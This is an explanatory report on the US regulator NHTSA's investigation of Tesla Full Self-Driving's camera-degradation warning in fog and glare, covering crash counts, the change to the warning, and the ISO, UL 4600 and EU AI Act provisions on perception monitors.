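Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires the driver to be ready to take over. It includes a monitor that should warn the driver when sun glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating this monitor in October 2024 after four reported crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

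In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA as writing that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also wrote that FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the monitor after the fatal crash, but Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

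NHTSA made these assessments during an open investigation and has not made a final decision on whether the vehicles are defective. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that NHTSA upgrades an investigation to an engineering analysis when it has found enough evidence to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. NHTSA also suspects that Tesla has under-reported crashes, because Tesla said that limits in its data kept it from identifying them consistently.

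The investigation was still open in July 2026. According to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, which cites the news site Electrek, NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August. One concerns an internal document about radar, which NHTSA thinks may show that Tesla knew of weaknesses in a camera-only system. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. This matters because detecting a degraded camera in time doesn't help if the driver fails to notice the warning.

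The nine incidents aren't enough to calculate the monitor's recall. That would require the total number of times poor visibility caused FSD to fail, including the times when the driver received a warning and took over safely, which crash reports leave out.

### Standards and law

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, and *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) explains that it is meant to complement ISO 26262. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to errors in the AI components of road vehicles.

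Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, developers must provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. A developer who relies on a monitor would therefore have to justify relying on both the monitor and its fallback. These standards mainly govern how developers identify and reduce hazards, and they don't set a single minimum recall or maximum delay for all perception monitors.

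Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components under EU vehicle-approval law. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly to cars that fall under that law. The requirements include human oversight and robustness against errors, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. It sets no deadline for the Commission to turn these requirements into rules for cars.
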